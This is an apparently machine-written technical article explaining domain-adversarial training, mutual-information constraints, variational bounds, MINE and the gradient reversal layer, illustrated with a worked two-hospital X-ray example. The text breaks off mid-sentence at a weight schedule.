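# Mutual-information constraints and domain-adversarial training against spurious environment differences

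## How a classifier learns the environment instead of the task

Domain-adversarial training is a machine learning method for building classifiers that keep working when the origin of their data changes. An *environment*, or *domain*, is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a camera angle or a simulator. Classifiers often rely on marks of their training environments, which leads to errors in other environments. Domain-adversarial training therefore requires the classifier's internal features to carry no information about which environment an input came from. This means that the mutual information between the features and the environment, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other, must be zero. To enforce this, a second network, the domain classifier, is trained to predict the environment from the features, while the features are trained to make that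 prediction fail. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard architecture.

### Two hospitals and two scanners

Suppose two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a classifier for one lung disease. Hospital A examines mostly very ill inpatients and hospital B mostly outpatients, so the disease is far more common in the images from hospital A. The hospitals also own scanners of different makes, and each make leaves its own trace in the contrast and grain of the picture. Take these invented counts:

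| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, scanner A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B, scanner B | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A classifier could ignore the lungs, label every image with the trace of scanner A "diseased" and every other image "healthy", and be right on 1,600 of 2,000 images, or 80%. Suppose also that the lungs show a sign that agrees with the true diagnosis in 75% of images, at both hospitals and for sick and healthy patients alike. A classifier that uses only the sign is right 75% of the time. One that uses both the sign and the scanner can't do better than 80%, because when the two disagree, the scanner predicts the diagnosis correctly more often, so the best guess always follows the scanner.

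Then hospital B replaces its scanner with the same make that hospital A uses. Its patient population stays the same, and 20% still have the disease. The classifier detects the trace of scanner A in every image and labels every patient diseased, so its accuracy at hospital B falls from 80% to 20%. A classifier that used only the lungs would still be right 75% of the time.

### Why training favours the scanner

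A neural network for this task has two parts. The *feature extractor* turns an image X into a list of numbers, the *representation* Z. The *label predictor* turns Z into a probability for each value of the *task label* Y, here "diseased" or "healthy". Training adjusts both parts to lower a *loss*, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual loss for classification is *cross-entropy*, which for each training image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. Logarithms to base 2 give a result in bits. A probability of 0.8 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.32 bits, a probability of 0.2 gives 2.32 bits, and a fifty-fifty guess gives 1 bit whichever label is correct.

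Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It pools all n training images and looks for the network f with the lowest average loss:

minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss formula has no term for the environment, so training can use any property of the image that lowers the average loss, whether it is a feature of the lungs or the graininess of the picture.

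Information theory gives the size of the gain. The *entropy* of Y is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has looked at the image:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Half the images in the table show disease, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Let D be the *domain label*, the variable that records which environment an image came from. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|D) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows D. At each hospital the images split 80 to 20, which gives

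H(Y|D) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

*Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(D;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|D) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

Since each scanner belongs to one hospital, this is also the mutual information between scanner and disease. It is symmetric, meaning that learning either variable reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount on average, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

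The lowest average cross-entropy loss a label predictor can reach from a set of features equals the conditional entropy of Y given those features. The figures for the invented hospitals are as follows.

| Features in use | Training loss (bits) | Training accuracy | Loss at hospital B, new scanner (bits) | Accuracy at hospital B, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sign | 0.81 | 75% | 0.81 | 75% |
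| Scanner | 0.72 | 80% | 1.92 | 20% |
| Both | 0.60 | 80% | 1.53 | 20% |

A network that already uses the lungs' appearance can therefore cut its training loss by a further 0.21 bits by also identifying the scanner. After the purchase of the new machine, that network does worse than chance at hospital B. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, describe this as a calibration effect in which ordinary training fits the predicted probabilities within each group of images to that group's disease rate. These probabilities are correct for the training data, so neither more images from the same two hospitals nor a better optimiser would remove the problem.

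### The same effect in real hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 14,515 of 42,396 images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) and in 1,353 of 112,120 from the NIH (1.2%). Part of that gap may come from labelling, because the software used to label Mount Sinai's reports also counted cases that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Applying the formula above to these counts gives 0.15 bits of mutual information between hospital and pneumonia. The entropy of the pneumonia label is 0.48 bits, so knowing the hospital removes about a third of the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

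The researchers scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking images by hospital alone achieves 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. It reached only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help to distinguish patients. On images from a third source, a hospital network in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, with wide margins of error, so pooling the data did not clearly harm the classifier. Pooling did inflate the score on new images from the original two hospitals, which a buyer would have used to judge the classifier.

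Zech and colleagues isolated the cause in a further experiment. They drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
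| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The two scores agree when the rates are equal, but when the rates are unequal, the score on familiar hospitals rises and the score in Indiana falls. The Indiana set had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its individual scores are imprecise (the 95% interval for 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap is significant in all four unbalanced cohorts and not in the balanced one.

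Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

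### Spurious features

The scanner trace is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the task label in training only because of how the environments differ. Image backgrounds are a common source of such features. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) give the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand around them. They ran ERM on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on the unexpected background. ERM classified 93.6% of test images correctly, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 exceptions from training, overall accuracy fell to 68.4% and worst-group accuracy to 33.4%. Even a few counterexamples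 thus make ERM rely much less on the spurious feature, but there are none when hospital and diagnosis coincide completely. The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy in both runs also illustrates a point Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, that averages can conceal systematic failure on a small group.

The problem persists in large pretrained networks. Many medical classifiers now add a small label predictor to a feature extractor already trained on huge collections of unlabelled images. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, examined 20 such extractors for microscope images of tissue. A nearest-neighbour test on the features alone identified the medical centre with a balanced accuracy (the average over centres) between 0.91 and 1.00,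 and told tumour from normal tissue with 0.93 to 0.99. The features therefore capture both the centre and the tissue type almost perfectly.

Whether differences between centres harm a classifier depends on its training data. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) built training sets from two centres. They strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis in five steps, from none to complete, while keeping the number of images fixed. The test sets never had this link. Across six pretrained extractors and four cancer datasets, accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, though two extractors largely kept their accuracy on one breast cancer dataset.

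### Three problems that share the method

Researchers apply the same remedy to three problems, which differ in what data they require.

| Problem | Data with task labels | What D records | Where the classifier must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Source images only; target images come without task labels | Source or target | The target |
| Domain generalisation | Images from several environments | Which training environment | An environment absent from training |
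| Removal of a known attribute | All training images | The unwanted attribute | Data where the attribute's link with the task label is weaker or reversed |

In *unsupervised domain adaptation*, the *source* is the environment with task labels and the *target* is the environment where the classifier must work. The target might be a hospital with thousands of X-rays but no diagnoses, and the source another hospital that has both. Ganin and colleagues designed their method for this case. Nobody has to add domain labels by hand, since we already know which hospital each image came from.

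In *domain generalisation*, no data from the target environment are available during training. For example, a classifier might learn from patient data with diagnoses from five hospitals and then have to work at a sixth whose data it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that this is possible only by assuming that some statistical regularity holds across the training environments and the unseen one. Algorithms differ in which regularity they assume, and there are no target data to check the choice against.

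The *removal of a known attribute* does not require data from separate places. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) used detecting fluid around the lungs as the task and the patient's sex as the attribute to remove. In its general set-up, the two labels correlate positively in the training data and negatively in the test data, so a classifier that relies on the attribute does badly. Every training image needs a label for the attribute, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their portable X-rays apart without error. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in equipment only afterwards, when they inspected the images by hand. A domain label that recorded only the hospital would not have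 captured this difference.

### The proposal and its assumption

The proposal is to train features Z that predict the task label while keeping I(Z;D) at or close to zero. In the two-hospital example, the feature extractor would have to discard the contrast and grain that identify the scanner, so no label predictor could use them. Ganin and colleagues took the idea from earlier theory on domain adaptation, according to which a good representation for transfer is one from which an algorithm cannot learn to identify the origin of the input.

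Comparisons between existing extractors give the idea some indirect support. Grisi and colleagues found that the easier it was to predict the centre from an extractor's features, the less those features grouped images by tissue type rather than by centre (rank correlation −0.94). Extractors that grouped by tissue type also lost less accuracy when the training data linked centre to diagnosis. But the extractors also differ in size and training data, and the study did not remove centre information from any of them. Carretero and colleagues tried to remove it with ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each centre's characteristic shift and scale from the features. Their combined score for accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 comparisons, with an average drop of 0.63 percentage points across all 48. ComBat leaves any subtler trace of the centre in place and may also remove information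 that the task needs, and the experiment does not show which of these explains the drop.

Spurious differences can also be corrected in the classifier's scores, outside the representation. Kina and Petersen trained an ordinary network to detect collapsed lungs from images in which a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, usually accompanied the disease. On images that showed one without the other, its AUC was 0.23, well below chance. Rescaling the scores separately for images with and without a drain raised the AUC to 0.73 without changing Z, so the features already contained the medical evidence. This correction requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

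The proposal assumes that whatever distinguishes the environments is not needed for the task. Scanner grain fits this assumption well. Ganin and colleagues state a related condition, that a single classifier must exist that does well in both source and target. The lung sign in the example meets their condition, with 75% accuracy at either hospital, but does not quite fit the assumption. Because hospital A has more sick patients, the sign appears in 65% of its images and in 35% of those from hospital B. The sign by itself therefore carries 0.07 bits of information about the hospital, and a strict ban on such information would exclude it along with the scanner grain.

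## From an information constraint to a competing domain classifier

As an optimisation problem, the proposal is

minimise over F and C: L(F, C), subject to I(Z;D) = 0

where F is the feature extractor, C is the label predictor and L is the task loss on the images that have task labels. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, stated it this way for a network that classifies images of an agent as expert or novice behaviour. The difficulty lies in the constraint, because there is no practical way to calculate I(Z;D) for the features of a neural network. Domain-adversarial training estimates it from the errors of a domain classifier.

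### Why the information is hard to calculate

In terms of probability densities, the mutual information between a continuous Z and a discrete D is

I(Z;D) = Σ_d p(d) ∫ p(z|d) log₂ [p(z|d) / p(z)] dz

Here p(d) is the share of images that come from environment d, p(z|d) is the density of feature vectors in that environment, and p(z) is their density in the pooled data. We can find p(d) by counting images, but the two densities are hard to calculate because a network outputs one feature vector per image and no formula for how those vectors are distributed. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that exact calculation of mutual information is feasible only for discrete variables and for a few families of known distributions. The lung sign in the two-hospital example is discrete, either present or absent, so a short sum was enough to calculate its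 0.07 bits of information about the hospital.

Cutting each feature into bins and counting the images in each cell does not work here. With 20 features and 10 bins each, there are 10²⁰ cells, so almost all of the example's 2,000 images would sit alone in theirs. A cell with one image contains only one hospital, so Z would appear to identify the hospital perfectly, even if the features were pure noise. Belghazi and colleagues report that older estimators, including those based on nearest neighbours, also scale poorly with the number of dimensions.

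### Replacing the information with a classifier's error

The entropy formula from the two-hospital example, applied to Z and D, avoids the density of Z:

I(Z;D) = H(D) − H(D|Z)

The proportions of the environments give H(D), which is 1 bit for two equally large hospitals, so only H(D|Z) is missing.

A domain classifier provides a ceiling on H(D|Z). Let q(d|z) be the probability that it assigns to environment d after receiving features z. Its cross-entropy is

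CE(q) = −E[log₂ q(D|Z)]

where E stands for the average over images. H(D|Z) is the same expression with the true probability p(D|Z) in place of q(D|Z), so the difference between the two is

CE(q) − H(D|Z) = E[log₂ (p(D|Z) / q(D|Z))]

The right-hand side is an average *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure in bits of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The cross-entropy of any domain classifier is therefore at least H(D|Z), and substituting it into the entropy formula gives

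I(Z;D) ≥ H(D) − CE(q)

with equality for the best possible classifier, the one that outputs the true probabilities. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, introduced this bound for the study of noisy communication channels. In many applications the entropy term is itself unknown, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give as the usual reason why nobody can evaluate the bound. Domain labels are an easy case because H(D) follows from a count.

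Suppose the two environments are balanced and a domain classifier reaches a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits on new images. The features then carry at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits of information about the environment. If a better classifier later reaches 0.3 bits on the same features, this lower bound rises to 0.7 bits, although the features have not changed. The bound also depends on the proportion of images from each environment. If nine images in ten came from one hospital, H(D) would be only 0.47 bits, and a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits would not show that the features carry any information about the environment.

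The bound depends on the classifier's probabilities as well as its guesses. With the lung sign as the only feature (present in 65% of images from hospital A and 35% from hospital B), the best domain classifier assigns a probability of 0.65 to the more likely hospital. Its cross-entropy is 0.93 bits, and the bound equals the true mutual information, 0.07 bits. An overconfident classifier that assigns 0.95 instead makes the same guesses, but its cross-entropy is 1.56 bits. The bound is then −0.56 bits, which is useless because mutual information can't be negative.

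### The distance between two feature distributions

For two balanced environments, I(Z;D) is also a measure of how far apart their feature distributions lie. Write p_A and p_B for the distributions of Z in environments A and B, and m = (p_A + p_B)/2 for their average, which is the distribution in the pooled data. Setting both shares to ½ in the density formula gives

I(Z;D) = ½ KL(p_A ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_B ‖ m)

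The right-hand side is by definition the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between p_A and p_B. It ranges from 0 bits, when the distributions are identical, to 1 bit, when they do not overlap. With more environments or unequal shares, the same steps lead to a weighted version, which *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses to prove that the best discriminator attains the mutual information exactly.

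The constraint I(Z;D) = 0 thus requires Z to have the same distribution in every environment, a condition called *marginal invariance*. This condition applies to the overall distribution of the features, without conditioning on the task label, which is why the lung sign violates it.

### Training lowers a lower bound

Barber and Agakov wanted to maximise information, and for that purpose a lower bound is safe: when the bound rises to 0.8 bits, the true value is at least 0.8 bits. Domain-adversarial training pushes the same bound down, which guarantees nothing about the true value. Rearranging the derivation shows the gap:

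I(Z;D) = [H(D) − CE(q)] + E[KL(p(D|Z) ‖ q(D|Z))]

Training measures and reduces the first term. The second term is the unknown gap between the domain classifier's performance and that of the best possible classifier. The feature extractor can lower the first term by discarding information about the environment, or by rearranging that information until the domain classifier can no longer detect it. Rearranging the information increases the second term and leaves the sum unchanged.

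The bound can be zero even when Z identifies the domain with certainty. Suppose Z consists of two features, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, which always agree in images from hospital A and always differ in images from hospital B. Z then determines the hospital, so I(Z;D) is 1 bit. A domain classifier that can only add up weighted features, such as logistic regression, reaches its lowest cross-entropy by assigning each hospital a probability of one half for every image. This cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the bound is zero. A network with one hidden layer can compare the two features and reach a cross-entropy near zero. A label predictor with a hidden layer can therefore still use the hospital, even when the linear domain classifier cannot detect it.

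A low value of H(D) − CE(q) is therefore evidence of invariance only if the domain classifier is close to the best possible one. The classifier needs enough capacity, and enough training to keep up with features that change at every step. The cross-entropy should also be measured on images the classifier was not trained on, since memorising its training images can make the information look larger than it is. A low upper bound on I(Z;D) would guarantee that the information is low, but Poole and colleagues explain that computing an upper bound requires the density of Z given the input, which an ordinary deterministic feature extractor does not provide.

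### From constraint to penalty

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces a constraint with an extra term in the objective. For a limit of I_max bits, the new objective is

L(F, C) + λ (I(Z;D) − I_max)

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets the price of each bit of domain information. Under the strict constraint I_max is zero. The largest value that H(D) − CE(q) can take over all domain classifiers is I(Z;D), so putting that expression in its place turns the problem into a contest:

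minimise over F and C, maximise over q: L(F, C) + λ [H(D) − CE(q)]

Because H(D) is constant, only −λ CE(q) affects training. Training updates the domain classifier to lower its cross-entropy and the feature extractor to raise it. It also updates the feature extractor and the label predictor together to lower the task loss. In *Information-theoretic regularization for Multi-source Domain Adaptation*, Park and Lee (2021) update the domain classifier first, then the feature extractor, then the label predictor for each batch of images. Stadie and colleagues obtain the opposing updates with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature extractor.

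The two hospitals illustrate the effect of the weight λ. Suppose the feature extractor can keep or drop the lung sign and the scanner trace, but can't keep only part of either. The task losses L come from the earlier example, and the last three columns give L + λ I(Z;D).

| Features kept | Task loss (bits) | I(Z;D) (bits) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
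| Lung sign | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.82 | **0.88** | 1.14 |
| Scanner | 0.72 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.72 | 5.72 |
| Both | 0.60 | 1 | **0.70** | 1.60 | 5.60 |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. Below a weight of about 0.23, the scanner trace helps prediction more than it adds to the penalty, so training keeps both features. Between 0.23 and about 2.9, training keeps only the lung sign, as intended. Above 2.9, the penalty on even the 0.07 bits in the lung sign outweighs the sign's contribution to prediction, and the best choice is to discard both features and guess.

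### Setting the weight or setting the limit

Stadie and colleagues used a fixed λ, as most later work does. A fixed weight is simple, but the amount of domain information left at the end depends on the data and the networks, and nobody knows it in advance. In *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) object that a fixed weight acts as a heuristic, regardless of the constraint in the problem statement. Suitable values also vary between datasets. Park and Lee settled on 1.0 for images of digits. For pictures of office and household objects, they tried starting values from 0.1 to 0.5 and settled on values between 0.1 and 0.3, roughly where accuracy was highest.

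The alternative is to choose the limit I_max and let an algorithm find the weight. Cetin and Celiktutan tested two rules. The first uses the penalty λ times the estimated information. It multiplies λ by 1.5 whenever the estimate exceeds I_max and divides it by 1.5 whenever the estimate falls below half of I_max. The second penalises only the distance from the limit and moves λ in proportion to the violation:

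λ ← max(0, λ + α (estimated information − I_max))

where α is a step size. They report that this second rule, an approximation of dual gradient descent, enforces the limit more precisely but takes more iterations to settle. Both rules react to the estimate, so they inherit its weakness. If the domain classifier misses information, the estimate drops, the rule lowers λ, and the feature extractor comes under less pressure exactly when it should come under more.

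The limit need not be zero. In the two-hospital example, a limit of 0.1 bits lets the features encode the lung sign but not the scanner, whereas a limit of zero rules out both. Cetin and Celiktutan make the same argument with a toy imitation task. Each observation consists of two binary digits. One records whether the observation shows the expert's or the learner's environment, and the other records whether the agent has reached its goal. The expert succeeds more often, so four-fifths of the observations at the goal come from the expert's environment, compared with two-sevenths of the other observations. The goal digit therefore carries about 0.2 bits of information about the environment, and a deterministic feature extractor with I(Z;D) = 0 could not encode it at all.

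For recordings of the expert and learner attempting the task, they therefore set the limit at 0.99 bits, just below the 1 bit that would identify the environment with certainty. When neither agent attempts the task, they expect progress towards the goal to be about equal in both environments, so they set the limit for those recordings at 0.001 bits. Tighter limits on the first kind of recording reduced the information that the features held about the true reward, but their effect on performance was less consistent. On a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 1 (the expert), a limit of 0.75 bits lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.77 on a balancing task and raised it from 0.86 to 0.90 on a reaching task, when the environments differed in both appearance and the agent's body. The scores varied so much between runs that these differences are weak evidence that the tighter limit helps or harms performance.

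### A second estimator

Cetin and Celiktutan estimated the information with *MINE*, the mutual information neural estimator of Belghazi and colleagues. MINE uses the fact that if the features Z carry information about the domain label D, true pairs of features and labels are distributed differently from pairs with shuffled labels. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) explains the method this way and applies it to gene expression.

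MINE trains a *statistics network* T(z,d), which assigns a score to each pair. A result of Donsker and Varadhan states that for any such T,

I(Z;D) ≥ E_true[T] − log₂ E_shuffled[2^T]

where the first average runs over true pairs and the second over shuffled ones. Belghazi and colleagues write it with natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats instead of bits. Each training step draws a batch of pairs, shuffles the labels to make the second set, and adjusts T to raise the right-hand side. The bound is exact when T is the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs truly than by chance.

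For the lung sign, a typical pairing (sign present at hospital A, or absent at hospital B) occurs 1.3 times as often as chance, and an untypical one 0.7 times. The corresponding scores are 0.38 and −0.51. Typical pairings make up 65% of the true pairs, so the first average is 0.65 × 0.38 − 0.35 × 0.51 ≈ 0.07. The two kinds are equally common in the shuffled pairs, so we average 1.3 and 0.7 to get 1, which has a logarithm of zero. The result is therefore 0.07 bits, as before.

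A domain classifier is a special case of this scheme. Setting T(z,d) = log₂ [q(d|z)/p(d)] makes the second term zero, because the probabilities q(d|z) sum to 1, and the first term becomes H(D) − CE(q). The statistics network's scores don't have to form probabilities, which helps when D is continuous, such as a camera angle, because a classifier would then need a full probability density. MINE requires only samples of the two variables, which *MINERVA* (2025) cites as an advantage when using it to select input features for prediction.

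A classifier's cross-entropy is a plain average over images, so a batch of new images gives an unbiased estimate of it. MINE subtracts the logarithm of an average. When that average is computed from a batch, its logarithm is too low on average, which makes the estimated information too high. A poorly trained statistics network makes the estimate too low. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds on the true value. The logarithm also biases the gradients from small batches. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the batch average with a moving average over recent batches.

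In tests on Gaussian variables, where the true mutual information is known, MINE's estimate was almost indistinguishable from the true value for a single pair of variables. For 20-dimensional variables, it was markedly more accurate than a nearest-neighbour estimator. The MINE paper also proved that the estimate converges to the true value with enough data and a suitable network. Its figure for the amount of data needed assumes that the network can closely represent the best T. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later accounted for the error due to a network's finite size. Poole and colleagues found that bounds of this type have either high bias or high variance when the mutual information is large. This is mostly not a problem for domain labels, because I(Z;D) can't exceed H(D), which is 1 bit for two balanced environments. However, both MINE and a domain classifier can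 still underestimate I(Z;D), since either network can fail to detect domain information.

### One classifier for many environments

D can take more than two values in this derivation. With five equally large environments, H(D) is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and the domain classifier has five outputs instead of two. Park and Lee built on this observation in their *multi-source information-regularized adaptation network* (MIAN), a method for unsupervised domain adaptation with N source environments and one target. Several earlier methods for this problem trained N separate two-way classifiers, each to distinguish one source from the target, and so did not account for differences between the sources. Following the proof by Roh and colleagues, Park and Lee show that a single classifier with N + 1 outputs is enough, because the maximum of H(D) − CE(q) over all such classifiers equals I(Z;D).

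They then relate the single classifier to comparisons between pairs of environments, using a measure called the *H-divergence*. The H-divergence between two environments is twice the largest difference in how often any one yes-or-no classifier of a given type outputs "yes" in them. They compute each environment's H-divergence from an equal mixture of all the others and average the results. This average is never larger than the average H-divergence over all pairs. This follows from the triangle inequality alone, because an environment's H-divergence from a mixture can't exceed the mean of its H-divergences from the environments in that mixture.

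By itself, this is another lower bound, and a small value might leave large differences between some pairs, but a converse bound limits those differences. Two environments can't differ from each other by more than the sum of their distances from the average of all N + 1, and each of those distances is slightly smaller than the environment's distance from the mixture of the rest. The pairwise average is therefore at most twice the average that Park and Lee use, and if either average is zero, so is the other. The connection to I(Z;D) is looser, because H-divergence depends on whether the classifier's answers are right or wrong, while cross-entropy depends on the probabilities it assigns. Park and Lee describe the two objectives as closely related. In training, they replace the ordinary cross-entropy with a sum of yes-or-no losses, one per environment, which gave them lower divergence and higher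 accuracy.

Park and Lee also argue that using a single classifier makes training steadier. When N classifiers each contribute a noisy gradient and their errors are correlated, adding environments does not average the noise away. They derive a gradient variance for the single classifier that shrinks with (N + 1)², but the derivation treats the variance of the summed loss as fixed even though each new environment adds terms to the sum. In their measurements on two digit datasets, the single classifier had much lower gradient variance, which is consistent with the direction of the claim.

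Features can lose information about the environment by becoming simpler altogether, as in the λ = 5 column above. Park and Lee found that the penalty sharply reduced the variety of the features early in training, measured by how evenly their variation spreads over different directions. They recommend giving the penalty a low weight at first, while the domain classifier's signal is still noisy, and adding a second penalty that stops a few directions from dominating. On the office images, MIAN already varied the weight during training. Adding the second penalty raised its average accuracy from 90.9% to 91.3% on Office-31, a dataset of office objects photographed in three settings, and from 73.1% to 74.1% on the larger Office-Home.

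With a constant weight and no second penalty, MIAN averaged 92.0% accuracy on five collections of digit images, compared with 87.7% for the best competing method. Park and Lee took the competitors' digit results from an earlier paper, but ran the competitors themselves on the two office datasets, using the same underlying network. There, MIAN without the second penalty led by 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points. In the most direct test of the single classifier, they replaced it with one classifier per source and kept everything else fixed. Accuracy fell on both digit datasets they tried as targets.

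## Domain-adversarial neural networks and the gradient reversal layer

Two groups turned this contest into a working training method in 2014. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) added it to deep image classifiers and introduced the gradient reversal layer. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) applied it to a network with one hidden layer, tested it on product reviews and gave it the name *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN). The groups then combined their work in the joint paper by Ganin and colleagues. Both groups related the method to a theoretical bound on a classifier's error in a new environment. They also noted its resemblance to generative adversarial networks, introduced the same year, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

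### One training step

A DANN is an ordinary classifier with a domain classifier attached to its features. After training, the user discards the domain classifier and classifies new images with the feature extractor and label predictor. In the original image experiments, the feature extractor had two or three convolutional layers, and the domain classifier usually had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Ganin and colleagues call these sizes arbitrary, but their theory requires the domain classifier to be able to represent every function that the label predictor can.

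Each training step for deep networks goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 128 images, half from the source with their task labels and half from the target without any.
2. Run all 128 through the feature extractor.
3. Run the source features through the label predictor and compute the task loss L_y.
4. Run all the features through the domain classifier and compute the domain loss L_d, the cross-entropy of its guesses about the environment.
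5. Compute the gradients of both losses by backpropagation and update all three networks at once.

Let θ_f, θ_y and θ_d be the weights of the feature extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier, and let μ be the learning rate. The updates are

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

The minus sign before λ in the last update makes the feature extractor raise the domain loss.

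Standard software minimises a single loss, so it would subtract both gradients and make the environments easier to tell apart. The *gradient reversal layer* supplies the missing minus sign. It sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier, has no weights of its own, and follows two rules:

forward: R(z) = z

backward: dR/dz = −λI

where I is the identity matrix. On the forward pass the domain classifier receives the true features. On the backward pass the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the feature extractor. No real function satisfies both rules, so Ganin and Lempitsky call R a "pseudo-function". With the layer in place, ordinary gradient descent on L_y + L_d performs all three updates.

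The derivation of the penalty assumes the best possible domain classifier, so the classifier would have to be trained to convergence before every change to the features. Ajakan and colleagues considered alternating in this way but found that updating the classifier and the features simultaneously worked well enough.

### An update in numbers

Let hospital A be the source and hospital B the target, each with its own scanner. The feature extractor has a single output,

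z = w₁ × lung + w₂ × scanner

where "lung" is 1 if the image shows the lung sign, and "scanner" is +1 for hospital A's machine and −1 for hospital B's. Both weights start at 0.5. The batch contains one image from each hospital, and both show the lung sign. Only the image from hospital A has a task label, which is "diseased". Its feature is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the feature of the other image is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

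The label predictor computes the probability of disease as σ(vz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and v = 1. For the labelled image, this is 0.731. The domain classifier computes the probability of hospital A as σ(uz − 0.5), with u = 1. This is 0.622 for the image from hospital A and 0.378 for the other, so the classifier assigns the correct hospital a probability of 0.622 for both images. Using natural logarithms, L_y is 0.313 and L_d, averaged over the two images, is 0.474. The learning rate is 0.1 and λ is 1.

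| Weight | Before | Gradient of task loss | Gradient of domain loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, w₁ | 0.5 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.527 |
| Scanner, w₂ | 0.5 | −0.269 | −0.378 | 0.489 |
| Label predictor, v | 1 | −0.269 | none | 1.027 |
| Domain classifier, u | 1 | none | −0.189 | 1.019 |

Both images show the lung sign, so a change in w₁ shifts both features equally and does not change the domain loss. The task loss alone would raise the scanner weight to 0.527, because the only labelled image is diseased and carries scanner A's trace. Subtracting the domain gradient changes the scanner weight's gradient from −0.269 to +0.109, so the weight falls to 0.489 and the distance between the two features shrinks from 1 to 0.978. If λ had been below 0.71, the scanner weight would still have risen. Meanwhile, u grows, which makes the domain classifier more sensitive to the remaining difference.

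The minus sign must be applied only once. Ganin and Lempitsky correctly put a plus sign before the domain loss in the objective for use with the layer. The joint paper puts a minus sign there, although the layer already reverses the gradient. Following that formula literally would raise the scanner weight to 0.565 and lower u to 0.981, so the features would separate the hospitals better while the domain classifier got worse at identifying them. The joint paper's separate update rules have the right signs.

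### Raising the weight gradually

Because the domain classifier's gradient is noisy at first, the deep experiments increased λ from 0 to 1 with the schedule

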